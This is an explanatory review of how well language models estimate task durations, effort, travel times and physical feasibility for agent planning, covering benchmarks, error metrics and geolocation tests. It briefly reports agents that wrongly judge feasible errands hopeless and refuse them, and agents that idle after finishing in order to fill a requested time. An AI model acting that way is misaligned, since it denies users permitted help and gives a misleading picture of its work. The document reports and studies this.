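# Can language-only models estimate effort, travel time and physical feasibility when they plan for agents?

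## What does an agent have to estimate, and what counts as a language-only model?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Developers increasingly run these models as agents. The model picks an action, usually a call to another piece of software, reads the result and picks again, until the job is done or has failed. These agents plan errands and journeys, direct robots and schedule human work. Each of these jobs depends on estimates about the physical world, which may be wrong even when the plan is fluently written.

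Suppose a user asks an agent at five in the afternoon for a plan to collect a heavy parcel from a depot across town, which closes at six. The agent has to estimate several things that the message leaves out. One is duration, the time an activity takes, such as walking to the car or waiting at the counter. Others are distance and travel time, which depends on traffic as well as distance. A nine-kilometre drive may take twice as long in the evening rush as at midnight.

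Effort depends on the parcel's weight, the distance and ground it has to be carried over, and the person carrying it. Physiologists use metabolic equivalents, or METs, to express how much energy an activity takes. One MET is what a person uses sitting quietly, about 1 kilocalorie per kilogram of body weight per hour. A 70-kilogram person carrying the parcel for six minutes at 5 METs would use about 35 kilocalories (5 × 70 × 0.1), less than the energy in a slice of bread. A plan also has to consider whether the person can lift the parcel at all, which this calculation doesn't measure.

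Finally, the agent has to estimate feasibility, which is whether anyone can carry out the plan with the bodies, objects, places, time and means available. This depends partly on arithmetic, since the stages of the errand have to add up to less than an hour, and partly on facts, such as whether the box fits in the car and whether staff at the counter ask for identification. Gao and Wu (2026) separate hard constraints from soft preferences in *LLMs for Human Mobility*, a survey of language models in research on how people travel. Their hard constraints include opening hours, time windows, budgets, travel times and accessibility requirements, while a taste for museums is a soft preference. A plan that breaks a single hard constraint fails, however good the rest of it is. Some constraints are hidden because nobody states them. For example, a user might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash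 without mentioning that the car has to be there.

### Two senses of "language-only"

Researchers use "language-only" in two senses. In one sense, a language-only model is one trained only on text, such as GPT-3 (2020) or the first Llama models. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classes both as large language models. It distinguishes these from vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and from vision-language-action models, which turn what a robot sees and hears directly into movements.

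In the other sense, "language-only" describes the task. The model receives a typed request with no images, and the label applies whether or not the model was trained on photographs.

Most current frontier models are language-only in this second sense only. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and image input and text output for every current Claude model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same for that model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) also lists audio and video as inputs, alongside text and images. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page includes Gemini 4 Carbon in a comparison on reading charts, which requires image input. The pattern extends to models whose weights anyone can download. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes that family as "natively multimodal", meaning built from the start to handle more than text.

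A specification that lists images among a model's inputs shows that the model learned something from images, but not how much or at what stage. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is more explicit. It lists images, audio and video, alongside text and code, in the data for pre-training, the first and largest phase of training.

The two senses of "language-only" support different conclusions. If a model trained on text alone misjudges how hard a box is to carry, that may be because text leaves out much of the relevant physical information. That explanation is weaker if Claude Fable 5.2 makes the same mistake on a typed question, because it has also learned from images. It may have learned the wrong things from them, or it may fail to use what it learned when the question is in words. Likewise, a good answer from Fable 5.2 does not show that training on text alone is enough. Much of the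 published evidence mixes the two kinds of model, so an average across them can hide which conclusion the data support.

### Where an estimate comes from

When a model with no tools is asked how long the drive to the depot takes, it answers from parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) contrasts this with non-parametric knowledge, which a system retrieves from outside the model.

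A model's weights can reasonably store regularities that hold nearly everywhere, such as an adult's walking pace of about five kilometres an hour, but not this evening's traffic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three weaknesses of knowledge stored this way. Models state plausible falsehoods when a question goes beyond what they reliably know, their knowledge goes out of date after training ends, and they lack depth on specialised or private material. All three affect the errand. A model may invent a closing time for an obscure depot. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, so if the depot changed its hours in May, the model's weights can contain only the old ones. The parcel's weight is in a courier's private records, which were probably never in any training data.

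Estimates from memory also tend to combine several guesses, whose errors multiply. A model might estimate travel time by dividing a guessed distance by a guessed speed. If it overestimates the distance by a factor of 1.5 and underestimates the speed by the same factor, the travel time comes out 2.25 times too long.

Tool grounding replaces these guesses with facts or calculations from an outside system, such as a clock, a map database, a solver or a routing engine. A routing engine is software that computes routes, distances and travel times over a road or path network. Gao and Wu report that many travel-planning systems connect a language model to search engines and routing services, and add a separate module to verify or optimise the plan.

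For tools that fetch documents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a formula that shows where things can still go wrong:

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | q, d) × P(d | q)

Here q is the question, a is an answer and d is a document, and the sum runs over all the documents in the collection. The last term is the probability that the search returns d, and the term before it is the probability that the model answers a after reading d. Suppose the search finds the depot's current web page 80% of the time and last year's page otherwise, and the model reads the closing time correctly from the current page 95% of the time. If last year's page never leads to the right time, the system is right in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of cases.

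With a routing engine, the model doesn't have to estimate distance or speed, but it still has to request a driving time for five o'clock rather than a walking time or a driving time for midnight. It also has to add the wait at the counter, which no road map contains.

Perceptual grounding happens earlier, in training, when a model learns from images, video, sensors or physical action as well as from text. A model trained on many videos of people moving boxes might learn which boxes make them stagger, even if nobody wrote it down. Some developers train for this directly. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as a vision-language model that enhances Gemini's spatial, temporal and physical reasoning. Liang and colleagues survey systems that also learn through a body, by imitating human demonstrations or by trying actions and learning from the results.

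Neither kind of grounding substitutes well for the other. A model can't learn from video when a particular depot closes, and a routing engine has no data on whether the user can get the parcel down the stairs. A photograph that the user attaches to the request is another case. It supplies information about one parcel on one day, and a model can use it only if it has already been trained on images.

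### How an agent can correct a bad first estimate

Unlike a chatbot that answers only once, an agent can find out that its first guess was wrong and revise it. The usual agent design goes back to *ReAct* (2022), in which Yao and colleagues had a language model alternate between reasoning and acting. They expand the agent's set of actions, A, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so at each step the agent can either act in its environment or write down a thought. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it stays in the model's context, the text the model works from, and so affects what the agent does next.

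*SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a system for personal agents, describes the cycle as thought, action, observation, and then thought again. The system adds each tool's output to the model's context as an observation. If the observation contradicts the model's prediction, the model can change course in its next thought without a person stepping in.

On the errand, the agent might first guess that the drive takes 20 minutes and plan to leave at 5:20. It then queries a routing engine, which returns 36 minutes, so it tells the user to leave now instead. The first estimate was too low by nearly half, but correcting it took one tool call.

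An agent can correct a bad estimate during a task only if it observes something that bears on the quantity before a step that can't be undone. An agent that wrongly assumes a parcel will fit on a bicycle discovers the mistake at the counter, with twelve minutes until closing and the car at home. A bad estimate can also keep the agent from making the observation that would correct it. If the agent judges the errand hopeless, it may tell the user so and never query the map.

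*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might fail, stresses that a workflow may let an agent keep acting even as errors accumulate. It recommends assessing an agent's permission to act separately from the reliability of its actions. For estimates, this means measuring a model's first guess separately from the finished plan, because the plan also depends on how well the loop corrects poor estimates and uses good ones.

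### How to measure the error

The simplest measure is the ratio of estimate to truth. If a task takes 10 minutes, an estimate of 30 minutes has a ratio of 3 and an estimate of 5 minutes has a ratio of 0.5. Ratios suit these quantities because they range from minutes to days, or from metres to hundreds of kilometres. Measures based on plain differences work poorly over such ranges. One common example is the root mean squared error, which squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) argues that this measure is useful only where the expected squared error is constant, which is rarely true of predictions that span several orders of magnitude. If a model estimates 15 minutes for a 5-minute task and 11 hours for a 10-hour drive, the drive dominates the root mean squared error, even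 though its estimate is only 10% too high and the estimate for the short task is three times the true value.

It helps to take the logarithms of ratios before averaging them. A perfect estimate then scores zero, and estimates that are double or half the true value are equally far from zero. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scores predictions this way, but first adds one to both the predicted and true counts because some of the true counts were zero. Durations and distances of real activities are above zero, so they don't need this adjustment.

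There are two ways to take the average. *Backtesting forecast accuracy* (2015) uses the ordinary geometric mean of the ratios, which is the exponential of their mean logarithm. It shows bias, but misses in opposite directions cancel: one estimate at twice the truth and another at half of it give a geometric mean of exactly 1. The typical factor prevents this by dropping the signs. With eᵢ for each of n estimates and tᵢ for the true value,

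typical factor = exp( (1/n) × Σ |ln(eᵢ / tᵢ)| )

The same two estimates now score 2, where a perfect set would score 1. This means they are typically too high or too low by a factor of two.

Correlation measures how closely the estimates rise and fall with the true values, on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers compute it on the raw values, their logarithms or their ranks. A rank correlation of 1 means that the model has put everything in the right order. That order is enough for an agent to pick the quicker of two routes, but not to decide whether that route will meet a deadline.

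The slope b comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the estimates e and the true values t, ln e = a + b ln t. If b is 1, the estimates grow in proportion to the true values. If b is below 1, the model's estimates for long tasks are too short relative to its estimates for short ones.

The errand shows how these measures can disagree. Suppose its three stages really take 4, 12 and 36 minutes, and compare two imaginary models.

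| Stage | True minutes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the car | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Wait at the counter | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| Drive to the depot | 36 | 108 | 21 |
| Total | 52 | 156 | 40 |
| Typical factor | 1 | 3 | 1.44 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Model A ranks the stages perfectly and has a perfect slope, but every value is three times too high. Each ratio is 3, each logarithm is about 1.10, and the exponential of the average logarithm is 3. With an hour until closing time, an agent that relied on Model A would judge the errand impossible, even though it would succeed with eight minutes to spare.

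Model B has a much better typical factor than Model A and the same perfect ranking, but it overestimates the short walk and underestimates the long drive. If only 45 minutes remained before closing, its 40-minute total would lead the user to cross town and arrive too late. Model A is also easier to correct. Anyone who knows its bias can divide its estimates by three to get the true values, but no single multiplier corrects Model B's.

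The "true" values also vary in reliability. A clock or a routing engine gives a fairly firm reference, but the reference for effort is often an average of human ratings, and random error in a reference tends to pull the fitted slope below 1 even when the model isn't compressing its estimates. Feasibility is usually judged yes or no, so there is no ratio to calculate, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses errands people could have done from one that sends them on errands they couldn't.

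## How well do models estimate how long a task takes?

The depot errand involves several kinds of duration, and a model has different information about each. Plenty of text describes how long a film or a haircut lasts. The time a particular person needs for a job depends on details that the request may leave out. The agent's own run time depends on the computers it runs on, which the prompt usually doesn't describe. A model's score on one kind of estimate is weak evidence of how well it makes the others.

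### Everyday events

*"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (2019) introduced McTACO, the best-known test of everyday durations. Its crowdsourced questions cover how long events last, how often, when and in what order they typically happen, and whether a state persists. Language models of that time, such as BERT, did much worse than people.

Four years later, *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023) gave the same questions to GPT-4. It did better than the other large language models in the study, but correctly answered only about 40% of the questions about event duration and typical time, the two hardest categories. The scoring was strict, because each question has several candidate answers and the model has to judge every one correctly. If a model judged each of four candidates correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all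 four right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). GPT-4 is also more than three years old, so its score can't be used to judge current models.

These questions are hard partly because people rarely write down what everyone knows. In *TComQA*, Nair, Sankar and Pal (2025) give the example of a museum tour, which may last a few hours but can't last months. They had language models extract such knowledge from dialogues and news stories, with over 80% precision. That tests reading more than memory. The distinction between hours and months is also much coarser than an agent needs, since a visitor with a train to catch wants to know whether the tour takes one hour or two.

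*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) tested more recent models and found a different problem. It asked models and crowdworkers how long a tweet's author would stay in the city they posted from: less than a day, up to 30 days, or longer. Many of the models saw the tweet's photograph as well as its text, so the test was not purely language-only. State-of-the-art models struggled, often relying on a prominent detail in the photograph and missing a hashtag.

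The human answers were not fully reliable either. Before the researchers resolved disagreements, the combined answer from four models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the combined human answer for only 36% of tweets. For one tweet about a holiday Bible school at a local church, the human answer was less than a day, while the model inferred that the tweet's author lived in the town. Yu and colleagues list this among the cases where an annotator judged how long the visit to one place lasted instead of the stay in the city. Such questions are hard because they require working out what the person is doing, and a model could fail at that even if it knew how long holidays last.

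### Work done by people

The evidence is better for paid work, because some workers record their time. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 software tasks from JIRA, a system that developers use to track their work. The model estimated how long each task took from its title and description alone. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, which drew on full knowledge of the code.

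The gap is wider for the logarithms of the times, where the developers' correlation was 0.67 and Claude's was 0.46. Squaring these correlations shows that the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in the logged times and Claude's for 21%. Giving Claude ten examples with their true times made little difference. Its correlation on the logarithms rose to 0.48, but its rank correlation fell to 0.39.

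Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and overestimates were more common overall. Some of this compression toward the average is reasonable. If a title reveals little about a task, the best guess is close to the average time, which is too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. The developers knew more about the tasks, and their estimates were less compressed. The result therefore depends on how much a short description reveals, as well as on how much Claude knows about software work.

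Newer models also compress their estimates, even when the prompt gives them a scale. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes an experienced person would need for various tasks. Both models are multimodal, but here they worked from written descriptions. One set of tasks was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real issues from open-source software projects that human annotators had sorted into four categories: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours.

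The prompt for these tasks contained calibration anchors, which are reference points showing roughly how long different kinds of task take:

| Kind of task | Time given in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Typos, one-line changes, obvious bugs | 5–15 minutes |
| Some investigation, changes to one to three files | 15–60 minutes |
| Several components, significant testing | 1–4 hours |
| Architectural changes, extensive debugging | Over 4 hours |

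The anchors have the same boundaries as the annotators' categories, so the models had the scale researchers would use to judge them. Even so, the models' estimates covered a narrow range and separated the longer categories poorly. The prompt also told the models to lean slightly high when uncertain, because engineers typically underestimate. Any upward bias on these tasks would partly reflect that instruction.

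The other set with human times was Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition challenges in which contestants try to recover a hidden string. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 got the order of the tasks broadly right but consistently overestimated the times. The Cybench prompt had its own anchors, from 5–20 minutes for trivial challenges to more than ten hours for the hardest, and no instruction to lean high. It asked how long an experienced person working alone would take, but the estimates were compared with the first-solve time, which is how long the fastest contestants took. Even a perfect estimate would tend to exceed the first-solve time, so part of the measured error may come from this mismatch.

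Liu and colleagues were using these direct estimates as a baseline for a method of their own, which doesn't read the task description at all. It infers a task's difficulty from which AI models succeed at it. For a model of ability θ and a task of difficulty b, the probability of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers fitted these values to the results of many models. They then used 170 tasks with known human times, collected by the evaluation organisation METR, to convert difficulty into time. The logarithm of human time rises roughly in a straight line with b (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by about 2.26. If a task takes a person 30 minutes, one that is two units harder should take about two and a half hours (30 × 2.26²).

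On Cybench, this method put 92.3% of tasks within a factor of two of the recorded time, far more than the direct estimates did. But it was calibrated on real human times, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had only rough anchors. It also requires many models to have already attempted the task, so an agent can't use it to plan a new errand.

Estimates may improve when the model can see the finished work. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), GPT-5 read condensed records of coding sessions, including the code, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates, and the correlation between their logarithms was 0.83. This correlation isn't comparable with Claude's 0.46, because GPT-5 was compared with people's estimates, not recorded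 times. GPT-5 gave the longer estimate in most cases. METR suggests that this is partly because its staff are specialists who work faster than the generic engineer described in the prompt.

Another approach is to ask the model only which tasks take longer, and use other data to turn that ordering into durations. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, wanted durations for nearly 18,000 tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They first asked a language model for them directly, but the answers were inconsistent. They then asked it which of two tasks takes longer, and combined the answers with survey data on how often workers do each task. The durations of all the tasks in a job, multiplied by their frequencies, have to add up to a working day.

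For example, suppose a barber only cuts hair and cleans instruments, each 12 times in an eight-hour day. One haircut and one cleaning must take 40 minutes together (480 minutes ÷ 12). If the model ranks a haircut as longer than a cleaning, the haircut must take between 20 and 40 minutes. The model doesn't have to produce a number, which is the step that went wrong in the direct estimates on Cybench.

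### Physical jobs

Almost all of this work happens at a computer. A search found no similar tests that compared a language model's estimates for physical jobs, such as chores, repairs or cooking, with measured times. Studies of chatbot use don't provide this comparison either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that Claude transcripts cover only what a user can do through a chatbot, which excludes physical work. Anthropic reports times of around half an hour for food preparation, but the examples it gives are planning menus and pricing dishes.

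*Haste Makes Waste* (2025) comes closest to a test of cooking-time estimates. It examines how well models schedule several recipes at once, using durations that GPT-4 supplied for each cooking step, mostly under ten minutes. To check for bias, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the same steps and found a similar distribution. This makes it less likely that the durations are peculiar to GPT-4, but two models that learned from similar recipes could easily share the same mistakes.

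Surgery is another physical job with good records. *PREBA* (2026) describes a system in which a language model predicts how long an operation will take. The system retrieves similar past operations from the same hospital, then averages several of the model's predictions with figures for the wider patient population. Because the prompt contains so much recorded evidence, a good prediction would show little about what the model already knew.

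Estimates for routine manual work can be very accurate if they rest on measurements. Methods-Time Measurement, an international standard, breaks a job into basic motions and gives each a time in units of 0.036 seconds. *Models Matter* (2026), a robotics paper, used it to estimate how long people need for several assembly tasks, then timed skilled workers doing them. The measured averages were at most 4% above and 8% below the predictions. Repetitive assembly is easier to predict than a household repair, where finding the fault may take much of the time. Still, the result shows that a written description of a physical job can be enough for a good estimate if somebody has already timed the basic motions.

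### The model's own run time

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How long a reply takes is therefore roughly

run time = number of tokens × seconds per token

A model can get some idea from the task of how many tokens it will generate. The time per token depends on the hardware, how many other requests the provider is handling and the speed setting, none of which normally appears in the prompt. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on an A100 (a data-centre chip), 8 seconds through an online service with network delays, or 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. An agent's total time also includes waiting for tools to respond.

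Garikaparthi ran four experiments on how well models judge their own run time. The main set had 68 tasks, ranging from writing a "hello world" program to implementing a regex engine, which matches patterns in text. A single reply took between 1 and 90 seconds. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B.

In the first experiment, each model estimated before starting how many seconds it would need. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The small models' median estimates were too low, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time. Their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times, while GPT-5's had a correlation of 0.55.

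In the second experiment, models judged which of two tasks would take longer. They were nearly always right on random pairs, so Garikaparthi built 26 harder pairs. In 11 of these, the task labeled more difficult was quicker. GPT-5 got only 2 of the 11 right (18%), while the other three models scored 45% to 55%. GPT-5's score suggests that it was judging time by apparent difficulty, but the evidence is thin. A model guessing at random would do this badly about 3% of the time, and if four models guessed independently, the chance of at least one doing so would be about one in eight. Some differences were also too small to matter much to a scheduler, such as the pair in which the tasks took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

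In the third experiment, the models estimated the elapsed time immediately after the task, with no clock or timestamps. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. In the fourth, agents with tools worked on six longer jobs, such as building a landing page or debugging a project. Their estimates beforehand were off by a factor of 5 to 10, and afterwards GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for jobs that had taken ten minutes.

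A model can make these errors and still have accurate information about how long things take in the world. It may correctly estimate that a loaf of bread needs about three hours, but be unable to predict whether it will write out the recipe in 4 seconds or 20. That information can even cause the error, if the model gives the time that a person would need. Learning its own speed would not, by itself, teach a model how long other tasks take.

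Models can compare durations by text length, which they can observe, but they lack the conversion from tokens to seconds. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), six open models judged which of two chatbot replies had taken longer to generate. The prompt specified that both replies came from the same model at a constant speed, so the longer reply had taken more time. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% once the prompt included token counts.

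The largest test so far, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026), covers much newer models. It used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from science questions to software projects that can take hours. Each agent first forecast how many minutes a task would take it. In a separate session, it did the task with no time limit while an outside timer measured how long it took. The agents were Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which now have successors.

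| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast (minutes) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Median run time (minutes) | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Geometric mean of forecast ÷ run time | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 3 |
| Typical factor | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Slope | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

The slopes are close to 1, so the forecasts grow roughly in proportion to the run times. Sol mainly overestimates by a steady factor, so dividing its forecasts by three would remove much of the error. Fable's forecasts are only 1.3 times too high on average but typically miss by a factor of 2.6. Most of its error varies from task to task, so no single correction would remove it.

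Earlier models did worse in a preliminary study that used only one kind of task, rebuilding a program from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast about an hour and a half almost regardless of the program, with slopes of 0.24 and 0.19. Opus's forecasts were accurate on average only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were much too long. Comparing slopes may overstate the improvement since then, because it's easier to tell a science question from a software project than to tell one software project from another.

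Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested whether agents simply quote human durations for their own work. They asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you" and how long it would take a skilled human professional. Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 for a person. These models evidently adjust for being faster than people, even if not by the right amount.

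Agents estimate how long a finished task took more accurately than they forecast how long a task will take, provided the session record contains times. Their accuracy comes largely from reading those times. For 23 finished tasks, the researchers asked each agent how long the task had taken. With the record intact, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from science questions, and without those the factors were 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

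Working for a requested time is a separate skill from forecasting how long a task will take, because an agent with a clock can stop on time without knowing how long the task needs. When the prompt asked for a set duration, Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%, but Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9. In 14 of 158 reviewed runs, Astra appeared to finish the task and then sat idle.

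### Comparison with the human planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Agents that forecast their own run time mostly overestimate it. The causes probably differ too, because a model has no experience of its own speed, while a person who underestimates how long a report will take has usually written reports before and knows roughly how fast they work.

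People also underestimate each other's work. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling tasks, a finance professional estimated that the average task would take 12.5 hours, but the analysts who did the work took more than 18. *FrontierFinance* attributes the gap partly to the professional having imagined an efficient, familiar workflow, and partly to extra requirements that the analysts had to follow. Human schedules can also be too long. Across 63,206 operations in *Generalisable prediction model of surgical case duration* (2025), the median scheduled time was 150 minutes and the median actual time was 127.

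People usually correct for the planning fallacy by adding a margin, as the SWE-bench prompt in *BRIDGE* did. This would usually make forecasts of an agent's own run time worse, because Sol's forecasts were already about three times too high. It could help with long human tasks, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 underestimated those. An agent that adds the same margin to every estimate would tell the user to allow an hour for ten minutes of its own research, and could still allow too little time for a day-long job.

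## How well do models estimate distance and travel time, with and without a map tool?

Journeys are in one way easier to estimate than repairs or reports, because their duration depends mostly on geography. A model can therefore calculate it in steps that can be checked against a map. It has to locate the start and the destination, find a route between them, work out the route's length, apply a speed that suits the mode of travel and the time of day, and add any waiting and transfers. Models are much better at some of these steps than at others.

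### From coordinates to minutes

If the coordinates of both places are known, the haversine formula gives the shortest distance between them over the Earth's surface. It treats the Earth as a sphere of radius R = 6,371 km:

d = 2R × arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, Δφ is the difference between them, and Δλ is the difference in longitude. Suppose the user with the parcel lives at 51.50° N, 0.10° W, and the depot is at 51.55° N, 0.04° W. The expression under the square root is then 2.97 × 10⁻⁷. Its root is 5.45 × 10⁻⁴, and multiplying by 2R gives a distance of 6.94 km.

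Roads rarely run straight, so the next step is to multiply the straight-line distance by a detour factor, the ratio of the route's length to that distance. This example uses 1.3, but the factor could be 2 or more if a river separates the two places and the only bridge is far away.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | Haversine formula | 6.94 km |
| Route length | 6.94 × 1.3 | 9.0 km |
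| Drive in the evening rush, at 15 km/h | 9.0 ÷ 15 × 60 | 36 minutes |
| Drive at midnight, at 30 km/h | 9.0 ÷ 30 × 60 | 18 minutes |
| Walk on flat ground, at 5 km/h | 9.0 ÷ 5 × 60 | 108 minutes |

If a model places the depot 2 km too near or too far along the same line, the estimate for the evening drive is 26 or 46 minutes instead of 36. Placing the destination of a 1 km walk 2 km too far away would triple the estimate.

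Speed is a common source of error even with good map data. *Travel Time Prediction from Sparse Open Data* (2026) found that a naive calculation gave travel times 21% shorter than Google's on average. For the evening drive to the depot, that would mean an estimate of 28 minutes instead of 36. A model fitted to data removed nearly all of this bias, and its mean error was 8.4%.

Public transport adds waiting time. If a bus runs every 12 minutes and a passenger arrives at random, the average wait is 6 minutes, and each change adds another wait. *National-Scale Multimodal Accessibility Fields from Open Geospatial Data* (2026) compared calculated times with observed ones and found little average bias for walking, cycling and driving. Its public transport times were too short, because timetables leave out missed connections, unreliable services and extra waiting. A routing engine is therefore a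 less reliable reference for a bus journey than for a walk.

### Locating places from memory

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tests how well models calculate with coordinates and match them to places. It has 57,800 samples across 17 tasks. The researchers ran it on 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools and mostly with reasoning set low or off. All 14 are older than the current frontier models.

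GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on the distance between two points when the prompt gave their coordinates. When the prompt gave one point and asked which city was there, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 23% of the time, and the average across all 14 models was about 7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still named the right country about 97% of the time. Models often chose a larger city nearby. For example, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao when given the coordinates of Villanueva, Colombia, which is 50 km away. The scoring is somewhat harsh, because the reference database lists a single pair of coordinates for each city and a model that names an adjoining city gets no credit.

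An errand usually requires the opposite conversion, from a name to coordinates. In a smaller test closer to this task, Truong and colleagues gave models a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. On average, 8.3% of answers were within 0.1° of the true value, and the best model's rate was 12.4%. At London's latitude, 0.1° of longitude is about 7 km, which is as long as the entire straight-line trip to the depot.

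The haversine formula calculates the distance between any two places from their coordinates, but each town's coordinates are a separate fact, and a small town's may appear in very few documents. Supplying the coordinates can fix errors that look like poor spatial reasoning. GPT-4.1 tended to place Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States. Given the latitudes of Toronto (43.7°) and Portland (45.5°), it correctly placed Portland further north. On ten questions of this kind, its accuracy rose from 70% to 100%.

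The distance test in GPSBench used points at least 50 km apart, with a stated tolerance of 5 km or 5%, whichever was larger. That is too coarse to judge estimates for a trip across town. *UrbanGeoEval* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested models at the scale of a city. When given coordinates, the strongest models, such as Qwen3.5-397B and o3-mini, calculated distances almost perfectly.

Models' knowledge of places varies much more by region than their ability to calculate. In GPSBench, models named the right city for 14.7% of coordinates in North America and 11.0% in Western Europe, but only 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. Distance scores ranged from 75% to 83% across regions. Truong and colleagues attribute the gap in place knowledge to uneven coverage in training data.

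The size of the gap also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about addresses, roads and districts in 18 cities. GPT-4o did better overall than Qwen2.5-72B, but it scored 65% on San Francisco and only 37% on New Delhi, while Qwen scored 51% and 49%. Both models are old, and newer ones may show a different pattern.

### Street-level questions without a map

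Agents usually need more detail than the name of a city. The most recent test at street level comes from Choudhary, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LimoBench*, published in November. It has 82 questions about West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana, with answers taken from a fixed copy of OpenStreetMap, the free map that volunteers maintain. The main set has ten questions for each of seven operations:

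- finding a place's coordinates (geocoding)
- naming the place at given coordinates (reverse geocoding)
- measuring a route by car, by bicycle or on foot
- giving the compass direction from one place to another
- listing places within an area
- finding the nearest places of some kind
- matching two sets of places, such as every pub within 200 metres of a car repair shop.

Another 12 questions describe places indirectly, through nicknames or their surroundings.

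Without tools, models from different providers averaged between 0.5% and 12.0% on the main set, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring highest. GPT-6 Luna, a lightweight OpenAI model that the researchers used for most of their experiments, scored 3.1%. Nearly all of that score came from compass directions, one of seven equally weighted operations. Luna got 20% of the directions right, while random guessing among the eight possible directions would get 12.5% right.

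Extra reasoning hardly helped. Raising Luna's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 3.1% to 4.3%, while the average time per question rose from 6 to 28 seconds. A model that never learned a particular gym's address can't work it out by reasoning for longer.

The models may be more useful for planning than these scores suggest. A route counts as correct only if its length is within 1% of the reference, or within one metre. The routes are 0.8 to 6.4 km long, so the tolerance is 8 to 64 metres. A model that estimates 2.1 km for a 2 km walk scores zero, although the extra 100 metres would take only about a minute. LimoBench also scores distance rather than time, so it doesn't test whether a model chooses a sensible speed.

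Still, many of the underlying errors are large. In a preliminary test in four cities, Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash misplaced locations by hundreds of metres to several kilometres. They generally did worse in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York, though each result is based on only ten questions. An error of several kilometres would make most estimates for walking across a small city useless.

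### Finding a route through a network

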